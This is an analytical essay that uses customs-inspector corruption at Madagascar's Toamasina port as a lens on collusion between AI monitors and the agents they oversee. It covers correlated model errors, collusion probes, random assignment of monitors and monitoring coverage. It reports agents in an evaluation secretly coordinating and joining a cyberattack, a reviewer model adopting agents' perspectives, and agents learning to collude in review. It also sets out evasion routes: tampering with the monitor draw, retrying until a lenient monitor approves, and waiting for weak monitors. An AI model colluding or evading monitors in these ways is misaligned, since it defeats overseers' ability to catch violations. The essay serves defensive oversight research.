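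By contrast, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* explains how Google designed tests of this kind for earlier models. The model gets a coding task in one of the company's real research codebases, and the task itself gives it a chance to tamper with a safeguard, such as the monitor that reads models' reasoning. The testers add no artificial weaknesses, and a model that is just doing its job would have no reason to tamper with the safeguard.

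Tests like these are much closer to ordinary work than a test in which a memo announces that a low score means shutdown, and Gemini 4 Argon is newer than any model in the original peer-protection experiments. Google's finding is therefore good evidence against assuming that a capable model will undermine monitoring whenever it can. It does not show whether a model serving as the monitor would cover for another model, since a model could leave the safeguards around its own work alone and still grade another model's work too generously.

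### Agents that found a way to communicate

The best evidence that AI systems will coordinate without permission comes from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined it for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had been running a cybersecurity evaluation in which the agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages on a shared board that nobody had authorised. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 went on to join the attack.

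Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they wanted a passing score anyway. Because they shared this aim, they did not need to pay each other. Some risked failing their own tasks to help the others learn something, which a bribed official would be unlikely to do without payment. They recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined it because they expected the results to be useful to the group and were generally inclined to help their "peers".

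The agents had to work to establish trust, but it didn't take them long. More than 50 were using the board within a few hours of the first message. When they later ran into impersonation, they developed a way to sign their messages. The agents created their routine in a matter of days, while bribery in Maputo could rely on one that was already well known.

No one told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but their training may have encouraged them to cooperate. An OpenAI researcher noted that they had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to investigate how the behaviour arose, so it remains unknown how much that training mattered.

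The episode is limited evidence about monitors, because the agents involved were all working on their own tasks and none had the job of checking another. About 95 percent of them were instances of a single internal model. The attack does show that isolation can fail, and that agents built from the same model can start cooperating quickly once it does.

Online filing can keep brokers and customs officials apart, but a monitor can't be fully separated from the agent it checks, because the agent's actions are the evidence the monitor has to read. A developer can reduce this contact by withholding the agent's explanations from the monitor, as Anthropic does, and can try to close any other channel between the two.

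Wijk and colleagues had a related problem. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and the same model was behind about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. They found that it often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing, and they worried that its summaries made the agents' conduct look better than it was.

The investigators did not notice the model lying, but they were not confident they would have caught a lie. Better instructions improved its work somewhat, which suggests that poor judgment was at least part of the problem. Even with six days at OpenAI and access to unredacted transcripts, the investigators could not rule out that some of the summaries were deliberately generous.

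### Systems that make the same mistakes

Correlated failure needs the least of the three routes and has the most systematic evidence behind it.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers that hundreds of models gave to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's and Stanford's Helm. Good models often agree because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer.

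| | Hugging Face leaderboard | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer when both were wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Rate expected from random guessing | 13% | 33% |
| Extra agreement if both had the same developer | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |

Models from the same developer chose the same wrong answer more often, and a shared architecture added another 7.6 points to this overlap on the Hugging Face leaderboard. But these effects were small compared with the overlap between models that shared neither. On Helm, when a Google model and a model from the company Writer both failed, they picked the same wrong answer 99.9 percent of the time, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. A developer that buys its monitor from another company may therefore get less independence than it expects.

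More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for a shared developer. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure, which compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

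Suppose two models each get 70 percent of a set of four-option questions right. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 49 percent of the questions and would choose the same wrong answer on another 3 percent, so they would agree 52 percent of the time. If they actually agree on 76 percent, they exceed that level by 24 points out of a possible 48, which gives a similarity score of 0.5. A score of 0 means the models agree no more often than their accuracy implies, and 1 means they always agree. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer.

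Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and measured how similar each was to models from other developers in its band. Similarity rose with accuracy, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of the trend.

Researchers also tested how similarity affects a checker's judgment. Nine models judged other models' written answers as right or wrong, using only the judges' own knowledge. Every judge gave higher marks to models that were more similar to it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Differences in accuracy did not fully explain this link. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

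In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67 percent of a Llama model's. But on the multiple-choice version of the questions, where the researchers had the right answers, the Llama model scored 51 percent and the smaller Qwen model scored 41 percent.

If a judge model has learned something false, it will mark the same error as correct in any model's work. Kim and colleagues used this mechanism to explain why their judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially related ones. This can look like favouritism when the models come from one family, but it can happen without any preference for related models.

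These results may not apply to monitors. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier and tested them mostly on exam questions, whereas a monitor has to recognize dangerous commands. The studies also show that similarity correlates with generous marking, but not that one causes the other. Better models also make fewer mistakes, so two of them could share a larger proportion of their mistakes and still miss fewer violations together than a weaker pair would.

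Monitors can fail together even when their underlying models differ. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) tested monitors that approve payments, including several of the newest frontier models, and found that wrongful approvals spread among monitors that relied on the same evidence, whichever family the models belonged to. Ten honest inspectors at Toamasina would fail together in a similar way if they all read the same forged invoice.

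### When there is no deal to break

Customs reforms mostly target payment and trust, on the assumption that someone has to win the inspector over. If an AI monitor shares the agent's dispositions or blind spots, nobody has to win it over, so the developer has no relationship to disrupt. Replacing the monitor with a fresh copy would remove any history between the two systems, but the copy would have the same dispositions and blind spots.

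Keeping the monitor and the system it checks apart should still help against collusion through communication, the route most like an ordinary corrupt deal. For the other routes, the developer has to reduce what the monitor gains by colluding or raise the risk of exposure. Unlike a government, the developer can train its monitor to favour different outcomes, though it may have trouble confirming that the training worked.

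To address correlated failure, the developer needs a monitor that differs from the agent in the ways that matter for catching the violation. A greater risk of exposure does not help. Customs services have rarely had to think about correlated failure, because an inspector and a trader are already different people.

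## Detecting collusion from records of who checked whom

Investigators rarely see a bribe being paid, but they can usually look up which inspector handled which declaration. A broker who has a deal with one inspector needs that inspector to receive the broker's files. At Toamasina, the computer's assignment rule should have distributed files at random, so it looks suspicious if a broker's files keep reaching the same inspector. Chalendard and colleagues turned this idea into a test for corruption.

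The main results cover 45,058 declarations from before a November 2017 reform of the assignment system. In a typical half-year, the port's 16 or so inspectors handled declarations from 46 brokers, who filed an average of 173 each. The researchers left out brokers with fewer than 50 declarations in a half-year, to reduce the risk of casting suspicion on innocent ones.

The official rule requires each file to go to the least busy inspector. The researchers could not check this directly because the computer system kept no log of who was connected when, or of exactly when it assigned each file. They therefore had to look for patterns in the totals.

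### Measuring excess interaction

Faster inspectors get more files, but under random assignment, one who handles 10 percent of all declarations at the port should handle roughly 10 percent of each broker's declarations. Excess interaction measures the departure from this:

excess interaction = actual share of the broker's declarations − predicted share.

In the simplest version, the predicted share is the inspector's share of all declarations in that half-year.

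Suppose a broker files 200 declarations, and an inspector whose normal share is 10 percent handles 60 of them. The inspector's actual share is 30 percent, so excess interaction is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. Random assignment would have given the inspector about 20 files, with a standard deviation of

√(200 × 0.10 × 0.90) ≈ 4.2.

Sixty files is about nine standard deviations above the expected 20. Luck would rarely give the inspector more than about 30.

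This calculation treats the 10 percent as exact, when it is really an estimate. Chalendard and colleagues allowed for that with a simulation:

1. They calculated a 99 percent confidence range for each inspector's normal share.
2. They drew 1,000 possible sets of normal shares from those ranges.
3. For each set, they simulated the random assignment of every broker's declarations 10,000 times.
4. They checked whether the real number of files for each pair exceeded the 99th percentile of the simulated numbers.
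5. They flagged a pair only if it passed this check in at least 99 percent of the 1,000 sets.

In an average half-year, the test flagged 23 of about 690 possible pairs of inspectors and brokers. Over the whole period, the flagged pairs accounted for 4,661 declarations, or 10.3 percent of the total. A 1 percent threshold applied to 690 pairs could produce up to seven false alarms by chance, so a few of the 23 pairs may have been innocent.

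The researchers also tried the method on goods that gave brokers little reason to seek out a friendly inspector. There were no excess pairings among imports that owed no tax, and only 1 percent of declarations were in excess pairings among imports by trusted traders, whose goods no inspector examined. If a quirk of the software or work schedules had caused the pattern, it should have appeared in these imports too.

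The computer's initial assignments were already skewed, and the port manager's reassignments made them slightly more so. An outside auditor reported that someone was using the IT administrator account several times a day. That account can override basic settings, and administrators normally need it only a few times a year. The auditor also noticed long queues outside the office of the head of IT, who had no obvious reason to receive visitors. One inspector complained of never getting "the good declarations". After seeing the researchers' early results, the port manager admitted that manipulation was common.

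### How inspectors treated the flagged declarations

An unusual pairing isn't proof of corruption, so Chalendard and colleagues next looked at whether the goods were worth steering to a particular inspector and whether that inspector treated them leniently.

| | Excess pairings | Other declarations |
|---|---|---|
| Average tax rate | 36% | 30% |
| Average risk score, from 1 to 9 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Contractor questioned the price and sent a valuation report | 21% | 8% |
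| Potential tax above $20,000, where the researchers could estimate it | 50% | 26% |
| Inspector recorded fraud | 13% | 8% |

The goods in excess pairings were clearly riskier and more valuable to the treasury. Inspectors recorded fraud more often in these pairings (last row), but an honest inspector should find more fraud in riskier goods. The higher rate therefore does not rule out the corruption theory, because the raw figures do not show whether these inspectors were lenient.

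The researchers therefore compared declarations with similar risk, tax rates, products and origins, and allowed for general differences between inspectors and between brokers. The relationship then reversed. When excess interaction was 0.10 higher, clearance was roughly 20 percent faster, a saving of about four hours, and the chance of a fraud report was 2.8 percentage points lower. Inspectors also made smaller corrections to declared values and taxes.

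The finding depends on these controls, but any imperfections in them probably make the effect look smaller than it is. If the goods in excess pairings were even riskier than the controls captured, honest inspectors should have reported more fraud in them, not less.

Without the scheme, the average declaration in an excess pairing would have brought in $2,962 (26 percent) more revenue, and the port's total revenue would have been 3 percent higher. These are rough estimates based on the prices that exporting countries reported and the weights that the port measured, and they cover only this scheme.

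A few people accounted for most of the losses. In each half-year, the two inspectors with the largest losses accounted for 55 percent, though they were not necessarily the same two from one half-year to the next. The top five brokers accounted for about 72 percent.

### Why the most corrupt inspectors looked like top performers

The inspectors who cost the treasury the most also tended to collect more tax per declaration than their colleagues, because the scheme gave them a larger share of the valuable declarations. Even after a generous discount, a large shipment can bring in more tax than a small one taxed in full.

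Suppose two inspectors, one of them corrupt, each handle 100 declarations. The tax due is $30,000 on a large declaration and $5,000 on a small one. The corrupt inspector gets twice as many large declarations as the other inspector and collects a fifth less tax than is due on each of them.

| | Honest inspector | Corrupt inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Large declarations | 25 | 50 |
| Tax collected on each large declaration | $30,000 | $24,000 |
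| Small declarations | 75 | 50 |
| Tax collected on each small declaration | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Average tax collected per declaration | $11,250 | $14,500 |
| Tax lost | $0 | $300,000 |

A manager who looked only at average revenue would rate the corrupt inspector 29 percent higher. The port paid bonuses for fast clearance and high revenue, so it may have rewarded some inspectors for taking part in the scheme.

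Chalendard and colleagues exposed the problem by separating large declarations from small ones. Inspectors with more excess interaction collected substantially less on the large declarations, but not on the small ones. The World Bank's *Five operational lessons from new research on corruption in customs* notes that these inspectors' good results on paper had made them harder to catch.

### Could the pattern be innocent?

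An inspector might clear a familiar broker's goods quickly for good reasons, and a busy inspector might check everyone's goods less carefully. The researchers tested these and several other explanations.

| Possible explanation | How they tested it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| The inspector knew the broker well | Allowed for the pair's dealings over the previous six months | The lenient treatment remained |
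| The inspector was overloaded | Allowed for the inspector's workload that month | It remained |
| Few inspectors were on duty at night or on weekends | Removed declarations from outside business hours | It remained |
| A few inspectors drove the whole result | Removed the three most involved in each half-year | It weakened but remained |
| IT staff sent goods to honest inspectors who knew little about them | Allowed for each inspector's usual results with each product | Declared prices were still lower, and inspectors raised them less |
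| The inspector's relationship was with the importer, not the broker | Measured excess interaction with importers too | Importer pairings predicted nothing, but the link between broker pairings and tax losses also faded |

The last result is less clear than the others. The test covered only importers with at least 50 declarations in a half-year, who accounted for less than a quarter of the data. The link with faster clearance was robust, but the link with fewer fraud reports was weaker. The test does not support the idea that importers were behind the scheme, and it provides little evidence about tax losses.

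Familiarity also does not easily explain why the goods were riskier to begin with. A broker's reputation for honesty would not send the broker's most heavily taxed shipments to one inspector, though it might justify lighter checks. Inspectors were also most lenient where taxes were highest, as one would expect if they and the brokers were sharing the savings. The strongest evidence came later, when an outside firm took over the draw and excess pairings almost disappeared for a few months.

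Even so, the method detects only corruption that pairs certain brokers and inspectors more often than chance would. If a random draw pairs a broker and an inspector who are both willing to cheat, their deal produces no excess interaction. If every inspector were equally corrupt, brokers would have no reason to choose between them, and the port would look clean. In Tunisia, where bribery was common despite random assignment, a search for excess interaction might have found nothing.

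### Which records an AI developer would need

A developer could run a similar test on its monitors if it kept the right records.

| Record at the port | Equivalent for an AI monitor |
|---|---|
| Inspector | The monitor's model, version and instructions |
| Broker | The monitored system |
| Assignment rule | How the developer chose a monitor for each action |
| Tax rate and risk score | How risky the action looked, according to something other than the monitor |
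| Inspector's decision | The monitor's verdict |
| Exporters' prices and port weights | What later turned out to be true, from software tests or a human investigation |

The date of each check also matters, because a monitor's behaviour may change as it gains experience. *PROVE* (2026), a study of AI agents that review each other's work, concludes that the agents learn to collude over a series of tasks when the feedback rewards them for accepting work without evidence. An average over the whole series could hide this change.

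The pairings of monitors and agents will usually be less informative than the pairings at Toamasina were, because an AI agent normally can't influence which monitor it gets. The monitors' verdicts should be more useful, because a developer can check whether a monitor passes more of one agent's violations than its record with other agents would predict, after allowing for how hard that agent's violations are to catch.

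Suppose two monitors review violations by two agents, and later investigation establishes that all of the actions really were violations. The monitors wrongly approve the following shares:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor 1 | 20% | 5% |
| Monitor 2 | 6% | 5% |

Monitor 2's results suggest that agent A's violations are only slightly harder to catch than agent B's. We would therefore expect Monitor 1 to approve about 6 percent of agent A's violations, but it approves 20 percent. With 100 violations from agent A, 20 approvals would be about six standard deviations above the expected 6, if the 6 percent rate were exact.

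This would identify a suspicious pair without showing why the monitor missed the agent's violations. If monitor 1 and agent A came from the same family of models, they might share a blind spot. To test for that, the developer could show monitor 1 the same violations presented as agent B's. If monitor 1 then caught them, a blind spot would be an unlikely explanation, but that still wouldn't prove that it had knowingly let agent A's violations through.

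In their study of self-review, Khullar and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4 rate GPT-5's patches as a baseline. The comparison showed how much GPT-5 overrated its own broken patches.

A developer's knowledge of which actions were violations may also be biased. Teams tend to investigate approvals that later cause visible trouble, so a violation that a monitor helps to hide may never enter the records. Checking a random sample of approved actions would reduce this problem, but it could take a lot of work because serious violations are probably rare and the sample might have to be large.

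A colluding monitor could also look like a top performer. If it reports all of 95 minor violations but none of 5 serious ones, its detection rate is 95 percent, which is higher than that of an honest monitor that catches 90 percent of each kind. Developers should compare monitors on serious violations separately, much as the researchers at Toamasina did with the largest tax bills.

### When every monitor is the same model

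Many developers may have only one monitor. If one model reviews every agent's actions, its actual and predicted shares of each agent's reviews are both 100 percent, so excess interaction is zero whether or not the monitor is honest.

Running many copies of the model does not solve this, because they would all tend to make the same decisions, like inspectors at a port who are all equally corrupt. The developer could assign the copies at random and record which one reviewed each action. But if every copy approved 20 percent of agent A's violations, comparing the copies would suggest that those violations were simply hard to catch.

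Toamasina was different because some inspectors didn't seem to be part of the scheme. In an average half-year, 6 of the 16 handled no declarations in excess pairings. These inspectors may not all have been honest, but their work let the researchers see how declarations were treated outside the scheme.

A monitor from another developer could provide a similar baseline, although unrelated models often make the same mistakes. The developer can also check the monitor's verdicts without a second monitor, by having people review a random sample or by planting known violations. This would show how often the monitor was wrong, but the developer would need further evidence to decide whether those errors were collusion.

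### Looking for collusion inside the model

Unlike customs investigators, who cannot read an inspector's mind, AI developers can examine their own models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that looks for a pattern in those numbers. If a probe could recognise collusion directly, a developer would have less need for honest monitors as a comparison.

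In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained probes on committees of four AI agents. In some committees, they told a few members to secretly steer the vote towards a particular option. They then tested whether the probes could detect collusion in a card game where the colluders hid their signals in ordinary conversation. For each of the four models tested, the best method scored a colluding group higher than an honest one 99 to 100 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

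In the earlier tests behind these scores, every colluder had been told to collude and no honest agent had. A probe could therefore score highly by detecting the instruction, even if it could not tell what the agent had decided to do. At a port, this would be like accusing every inspector who had been offered a bribe, including those who turned it down. Mohsin and Rahman (2026) investigated this weakness in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, using 2,500 simulated committee discussions and 1,476 code reviews.

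Mohsin and Rahman therefore added agents that received the same instruction and refused it. The published type of probe ranked a colluder above a refuser only 46 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing. They then trained a stronger probe that treated refusers as honest. It told the two groups apart almost perfectly, but a refuser's prompt also contained a note saying the agent had declined. When they removed the instruction, the note and the private messages from the text, the probe's score fell from 100 percent to 61 percent.

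Removing text also gives the probe unfamiliar material, which could account for part of the drop. In repeat tests with two other models and with the code reviews, the score fell less, to between 75 and 80 percent. But the stronger probe also flagged 59 percent of the groups that received the instruction and never acted on it, and 90 percent of those that acted. It seems to have responded mostly to the instruction and only partly to the decision to act on it.

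The timing of a test can also inflate its results. After a committee has voted, a simple rule that checks for votes for the colluders' preferred option separates successful collusion from honest discussion 99 percent of the time, but it detects nothing before the vote. An AI monitor that detects a violation only after the damage is done would have a similar problem.

Reading the public discussion was a less effective way to detect collusion than using the probes. In 57 percent of the committee attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the group's preferred option before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman's best detector based on members' public positions caught only 5 percent of attempts when they allowed false alarms in 1 percent of honest discussions. Attempts without this public support usually failed and made up only 19 percent of the successful ones, so the public record was more informative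 about the attempts that succeeded, which mattered most.

The researchers did find some evidence that a probe can detect the decision itself. They gave agents identical prompts, let each choose whether to collude, and trained a probe on the choices. With the instruction removed, this probe still ranked colluders above refusers 73 percent of the time. But at a 1 percent false alarm rate, it caught only 45 percent of attempts.

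Another test used agents trained to pursue the colluders' goal, so no prompt had to mention it. This is closer to the danger of a monitor that simply favours the same outcomes as the agent it checks. The stronger probe ranked these agents as more suspicious than honestly trained ones more than 99 percent of the time. But at the alarm threshold from the earlier tests, it also flagged 21 to 28 percent of the honest groups. The probe trained on free choices raised no false alarms but caught only 14 percent of the groups with the hidden goal.

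Probes have done less well when collusion develops without instruction or special training. Mohsin and Rahman tried their probe on records of such collusion from another research team, and it did no better than guessing. A simple classifier that counted words scored 89 percent, because those agents discussed their collusion openly. Agents will not always do so. In one environment that Rose and colleagues examined, agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

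## Random assignment and who controls the draw

Records can expose a corrupt pairing, but usually only after the goods have left the port. Customs services would rather prevent such pairings, and most try to by choosing inspectors at random.

Suppose a broker has a deal with the one corrupt inspector at a port. If the broker can choose who checks the shipment, it makes no difference that the other inspectors are honest. Under a random draw, the broker learns who will check the shipment only after filing the declaration. The two can still carry out their deal if the draw pairs them, but they can't arrange the pairing in advance.

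This makes a false declaration a gamble. In the earlier example, the importer gains $4,000 from the false price after paying the bribe. Suppose an honest inspector always catches the lie, collects the full tax and adds a $3,000 fine. If a share q of the inspectors would take the bribe, the importer's expected gain from lying is

q × $4,000 − (1 − q) × $3,000.

Lying costs the importer $1,600 on average if 20 percent of the inspectors are corrupt, but earns $1,200 if 60 percent are. The importer breaks even at about 43 percent, or at a lower share if honest inspectors sometimes miss the lie.

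Random assignment is the default setting in ASYCUDA, the widely used customs software that Toamasina runs, and Chalendard and colleagues report that agencies with other software typically assign at random too. Courts have the same problem, since litigants would like to pick their judge, and 162 countries assign cases at random.

The official rule at Toamasina sent each file to the least busy inspector, so it was not strictly random. A broker outside the building could not predict which inspector would get a file, but anyone who could see the queues might have been able to.

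In 2014, corruption cases revealed that customs officers in one of China's southern coastal provinces, including some responsible for stopping smuggling, were working with smugglers. The same year, China Customs introduced what it calls dual automatic random selection. Wei (2017) explains in *China's latest initiatives to enhance Customs integrity and compliance* that a computer randomly selects both the shipments to inspect and the officers who will inspect them. This prevents traders from predicting whether customs will open a container and officers from promising to be the ones who open it.

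The scheme may lose some of the benefit of officers' judgment. In figures from March 2017, about 8.8 percent of inspections under it led to a seizure, compared with 20 percent when officers chose shipments on the spot, about 10 percent under preset risk criteria, and 3.9 percent under ordinary sampling. The comparison is rough, partly because the random system also uses risk criteria that officials set beforehand. A high seizure rate also doesn't prove that officers chose honestly, since they could have caught many smugglers while leaving their friends' containers alone. Wei, a policy adviser at China Customs, gives no figures for collusion before and after the change.

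### An outside draw at Toamasina

Toamasina was already officially assigning inspectors at random when about a tenth of its declarations ended up in excess pairings. After Chalendard and colleagues presented their early results to the director general of customs, the service began internal audits, punished some inspectors, pushed others towards early retirement and suspended the head of the IT department. The director general also moved the draw from customs to GasyNet, the contractor that already produced the risk scores. From 18 November 2017, GasyNet assigned inspectors with its own software.

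Excess pairings had been rising, but they fell to nearly zero as soon as GasyNet took over. Tax revenue per declaration rose in the first few months. After about four months, however, the excess pairings returned, and the revenue gains did not last.

GasyNet could draw an inspector only for declarations it knew about, and it relied on the customs computer system to notify it automatically each time a broker registered one. Corrupt IT staff had worked out how to switch off these notices for short periods. They probably agreed on a time with a broker, who registered the declaration while the notices were off. Any other broker who filed then also bypassed the draw, probably without realising it.

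In the first year, 1,275 of 17,736 declarations, or about 7 percent, never reached GasyNet. The company identified them by comparing each day's list of declarations it had assigned with the list of those that had cleared customs. Any declaration that had cleared without being assigned had bypassed the draw. The check was simple, but the manipulation came to light only about a year after the reform began, when it had been going on for roughly eight months.

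The withheld declarations went disproportionately to inspectors who had been in excess pairings with the same brokers before the reform, so the old deals had apparently survived the interruption. On average, withheld declarations had risk scores 1.2 points higher than the others, and their declared prices were about 20 percent lower relative to the usual price for the same goods. About 36 percent of them were in excess pairings. Withheld declarations that reached a favoured inspector cleared especially quickly and were especially unlikely to result in a fraud report.

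Excess pairings were rare among declarations that did go through GasyNet's draw, apart from a few during a series of strikes, when fewer inspectors were working. Those accidental pairings did not lead to faster clearance or fewer fraud reports, so frequent contact alone did not produce lenient treatment. This supports the view that the earlier pairings were corrupt.

The effect on revenue was more disappointing.

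| | Before the outside draw | First year of the outside draw |
|---|---|---|
| Share of declarations that looked corrupt | 10.3% | about 2.6% |
| Average tax lost on each | $2,962 | $11,223 |
| Loss relative to the tax collected on them | 26% | 130% |
| Loss relative to the port's total revenue | 3% | 2.6% |

In the second column, a declaration counts as corrupt only if it bypassed the draw and was in an excess pairing. The share of such declarations fell by about three-quarters, but the estimated total loss hardly changed because the average loss on each one nearly quadrupled. Inspectors collected less than half the tax due on them. The insiders could withhold only a limited number of files without being obvious, so they may have reserved this for their most profitable deals.

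Chalendard and colleagues call these estimates crude. They also warn that the reform was not a natural experiment, so causal claims about it need caution. Much else was changing in Malagasy customs. The World Bank's *Customs Reforms in Madagascar* reports that Toamasina's inspectors had been under performance contracts since October 2016 and that 6 of the 15 were transferred. National customs revenue had grown by more than 15 percent a year in both 2015 and 2016, before GasyNet took over the draw.

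These other changes make it difficult to credit the draw with any rise in revenue, but they explain the pattern of pairings less convincingly. If transfers or fear of punishment had ended the deals, excess pairings should have stayed rare among the withheld declarations too, but that is where they returned.

Better IT infrastructure eventually stopped the manipulation, and the outside draw became standard. But the reform still depended on people inside customs. After a change of president, the government replaced the director general and several other senior officers, while important IT staff kept their jobs. The World Bank warned that this could threaten the integrity of the computer system unless somebody monitored it closely.

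### Why a random draw did not stop bribery in Tunisia

Tunisian customs also assigns officials at random, yet most transactions there involved a bribe. When most officials will accept a bribe, a trader has little need to manipulate the draw. In the shoe example, q at such a port is well above the break-even point, so the trader profits from lying even though he can't choose the inspector.

Random assignment can prevent a broker from always getting the one corrupt inspector in sixteen, but it can't make any inspector more honest, so it helps only if the pool contains honest checkers.

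A random draw also doesn't prevent brokers and inspectors from getting to know each other. The average broker at Toamasina handled 173 declarations in half a year, and the port had about 16 inspectors, so even a fair draw would have matched that broker with each inspector about 11 times.

For an AI developer, the equivalent of the Tunisian pool is a set of copies of one model, since they would mostly fail to report the same violations. Random assignment can't help much unless the pool contains models that differ in ways that affect what they report. Giving the copies different names or instructions may not be enough.

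A varied pool still has a weakness if each action gets only one monitor. If a fifth of the pool would collude, a fifth of violations will reach a colluding monitor, even if the draw is fair.

### How much a second monitor helps

The developer could instead have two monitors check the same action and block it if either one reports a violation. This works well if the two monitors rarely fail together.

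Let q be the probability that a monitor lets a particular violation through, whether by collusion or by mistake. If two monitors fail independently, the probability that both let it through is q². If their failures are correlated, it is

q² + ρq(1 − q).

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two monitors' failures. It is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the monitors always fail together. The term q(1 − q) is the variance of one monitor's result, counting a failure as 1 and a success as 0. Multiplying it by ρ gives the amount that correlation adds to the probability of both monitors failing.

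For q = 0.2, the results are:

| Pair of monitors | ρ | Probability that both fail | Probability that the second fails if the first has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Partly correlated | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Copies that always agree | 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

One monitor would miss 20 percent of violations. Adding an equally accurate, independent monitor would cut this to 4 percent, while adding a copy of the first would raise running costs and still miss 20 percent. If the two monitors' misses had a correlation of 0.5, the second would provide half the benefit of an independent one.

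A weaker monitor can therefore be the better choice for the second check. Suppose the first monitor misses 20 percent of violations and the second misses 40 percent, but their failures are independent. Together they would miss 0.2 × 0.4 = 8 percent. Two monitors that each miss 20 percent would together miss 12 percent if their failures had a correlation of 0.5.

Complete independence is probably unrealistic for AI models, since even models from different developers often make the same mistakes. But a developer can estimate the correlation from violations it already knows about. If each of two monitors misses 20 out of 100, and 12 of those are the same violations, the correlation is

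(0.12 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0.5.

This estimate mainly reflects the monitors' ordinary mistakes. Two models could make quite different mistakes on test cases and still both favour the agent in a rare situation the tests don't include, such as a decision about whether to shut it down. The developer would then have less protection than the calculation suggests.

Adding a second, independent monitor also creates more false alarms. If each monitor wrongly blocks 1 percent of harmless actions, the two together will block almost 2 percent. Two copies that always agree will still block only 1 percent, so a developer who looked only at user complaints might prefer the copies, even though the second one adds no protection.

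### Keeping the draw out of the agent's reach

GasyNet ran a fair draw at Toamasina, but corrupt insiders still controlled which declarations entered it. An AI agent that could change the software connecting it to its monitor would be in an even stronger position, because it could play the roles of both the broker and the IT department without anyone else's cooperation.

Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, argues that developers should protect the systems that record and display an agent's activity as critical security infrastructure, because records are useful only if the agent can't tamper with them. For the same reason, an agent should not be able to change the pool of monitors, the software that chooses among them or the signal that starts the draw. Moving the draw to an outside company would not be enough if the agent could still switch off the signal.

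This separation may be harder to keep at an AI company than at a port. An importer doesn't normally maintain the customs computer system, but an AI developer may want its programming agents to work on large parts of its own code. The developer would have to exclude the monitoring software from that work, or have people and other systems check every change the agents make to it.

The developer should also draw the monitor only after the agent has committed to an action, just as a broker at Toamasina was supposed to file a declaration before learning the inspector's name. An agent that knew its monitor in advance could behave well under a strict one and wait for a lenient one before misbehaving.

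A draw also loses much of its value if someone can repeat it until they get the result they want. In Toamasina, some customs brokers were paired with particular inspectors more often than chance would predict. Chalendard and colleagues found that the port manager was much more likely to reassign these brokers' declarations when the computer had first given them to other inspectors.

The AI equivalent would be an agent that receives a refusal and tries the same action again with a different monitor. Suppose 20 percent of the monitors in a large, varied pool would let the violation through. If the agent can make three attempts, the probability that at least one succeeds is

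1 − 0.8³ = 0.488, or about 49 percent.

A refusal should therefore stand unless a person or a more thorough review overturns it. If one report is enough to stop the agent, drawing a new monitor each time helps. An agent that needs three violations to reach its goal would have a 0.8 percent chance of getting all three through, compared with 20 percent if it kept the same monitor.

An AI developer could also copy China's other draw, which picks the shipments. Thoroughly reviewing every action is expensive, but the developer can randomly select some for closer review, including some that have already passed a light check. An agent then can't be certain that any action will avoid closer review, even if it knows exactly how the light check works.

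### Finding the runs that no monitor saw

At Toamasina, about 93 percent of declarations went through GasyNet's draw, yet most of the estimated loss remained. A high coverage rate can be misleading if the worst cases are among the uncovered ones. An AI developer has to check whether all of its agents' work reaches a monitor and how well the monitor performs on the work it receives.

OpenAI's monitoring used to leave out some training runs and other uses in which a model had access to tools. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company had concentrated on the uses it considered riskiest, which were its most capable models' work inside the company and its main runs of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for doing well at tasks. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman,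 2026) describes an outside test of this earlier system, done partly to estimate how much agent activity it covered.

OpenAI changed its rules after the Hugging Face attack. In August 2026, it announced that it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the more powerful Astra, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools. By late October, OpenAI was monitoring every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

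Wider coverage takes more computing power and can delay training. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models added about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run them. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened security and expanded the monitoring.

If the monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This can happen only if the run reaches the monitoring system.

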